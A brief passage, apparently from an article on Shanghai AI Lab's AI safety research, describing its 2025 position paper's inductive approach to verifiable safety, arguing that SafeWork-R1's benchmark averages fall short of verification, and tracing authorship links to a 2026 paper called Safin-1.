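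The laboratory has since moved towards treating safety as a continuing process. Shanghai AI Lab's *Position* (2025) proposes building a system that is verifiably safe at one moment, ensuring that each later change keeps it safe, and inferring by induction that it will stay safe. The induction depends on the first system being verifiably safe, and benchmark averages like SafeWork-R1's fall well short of verification.

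Chaochao Lu, the overall technical lead of SafeWork-R1, went on to lead the project that *Safin-1* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as "Safety from Within". The paper cites SafeWork-R1. Bowen Zhou is again a contributor, but Yunhao Chen is not.
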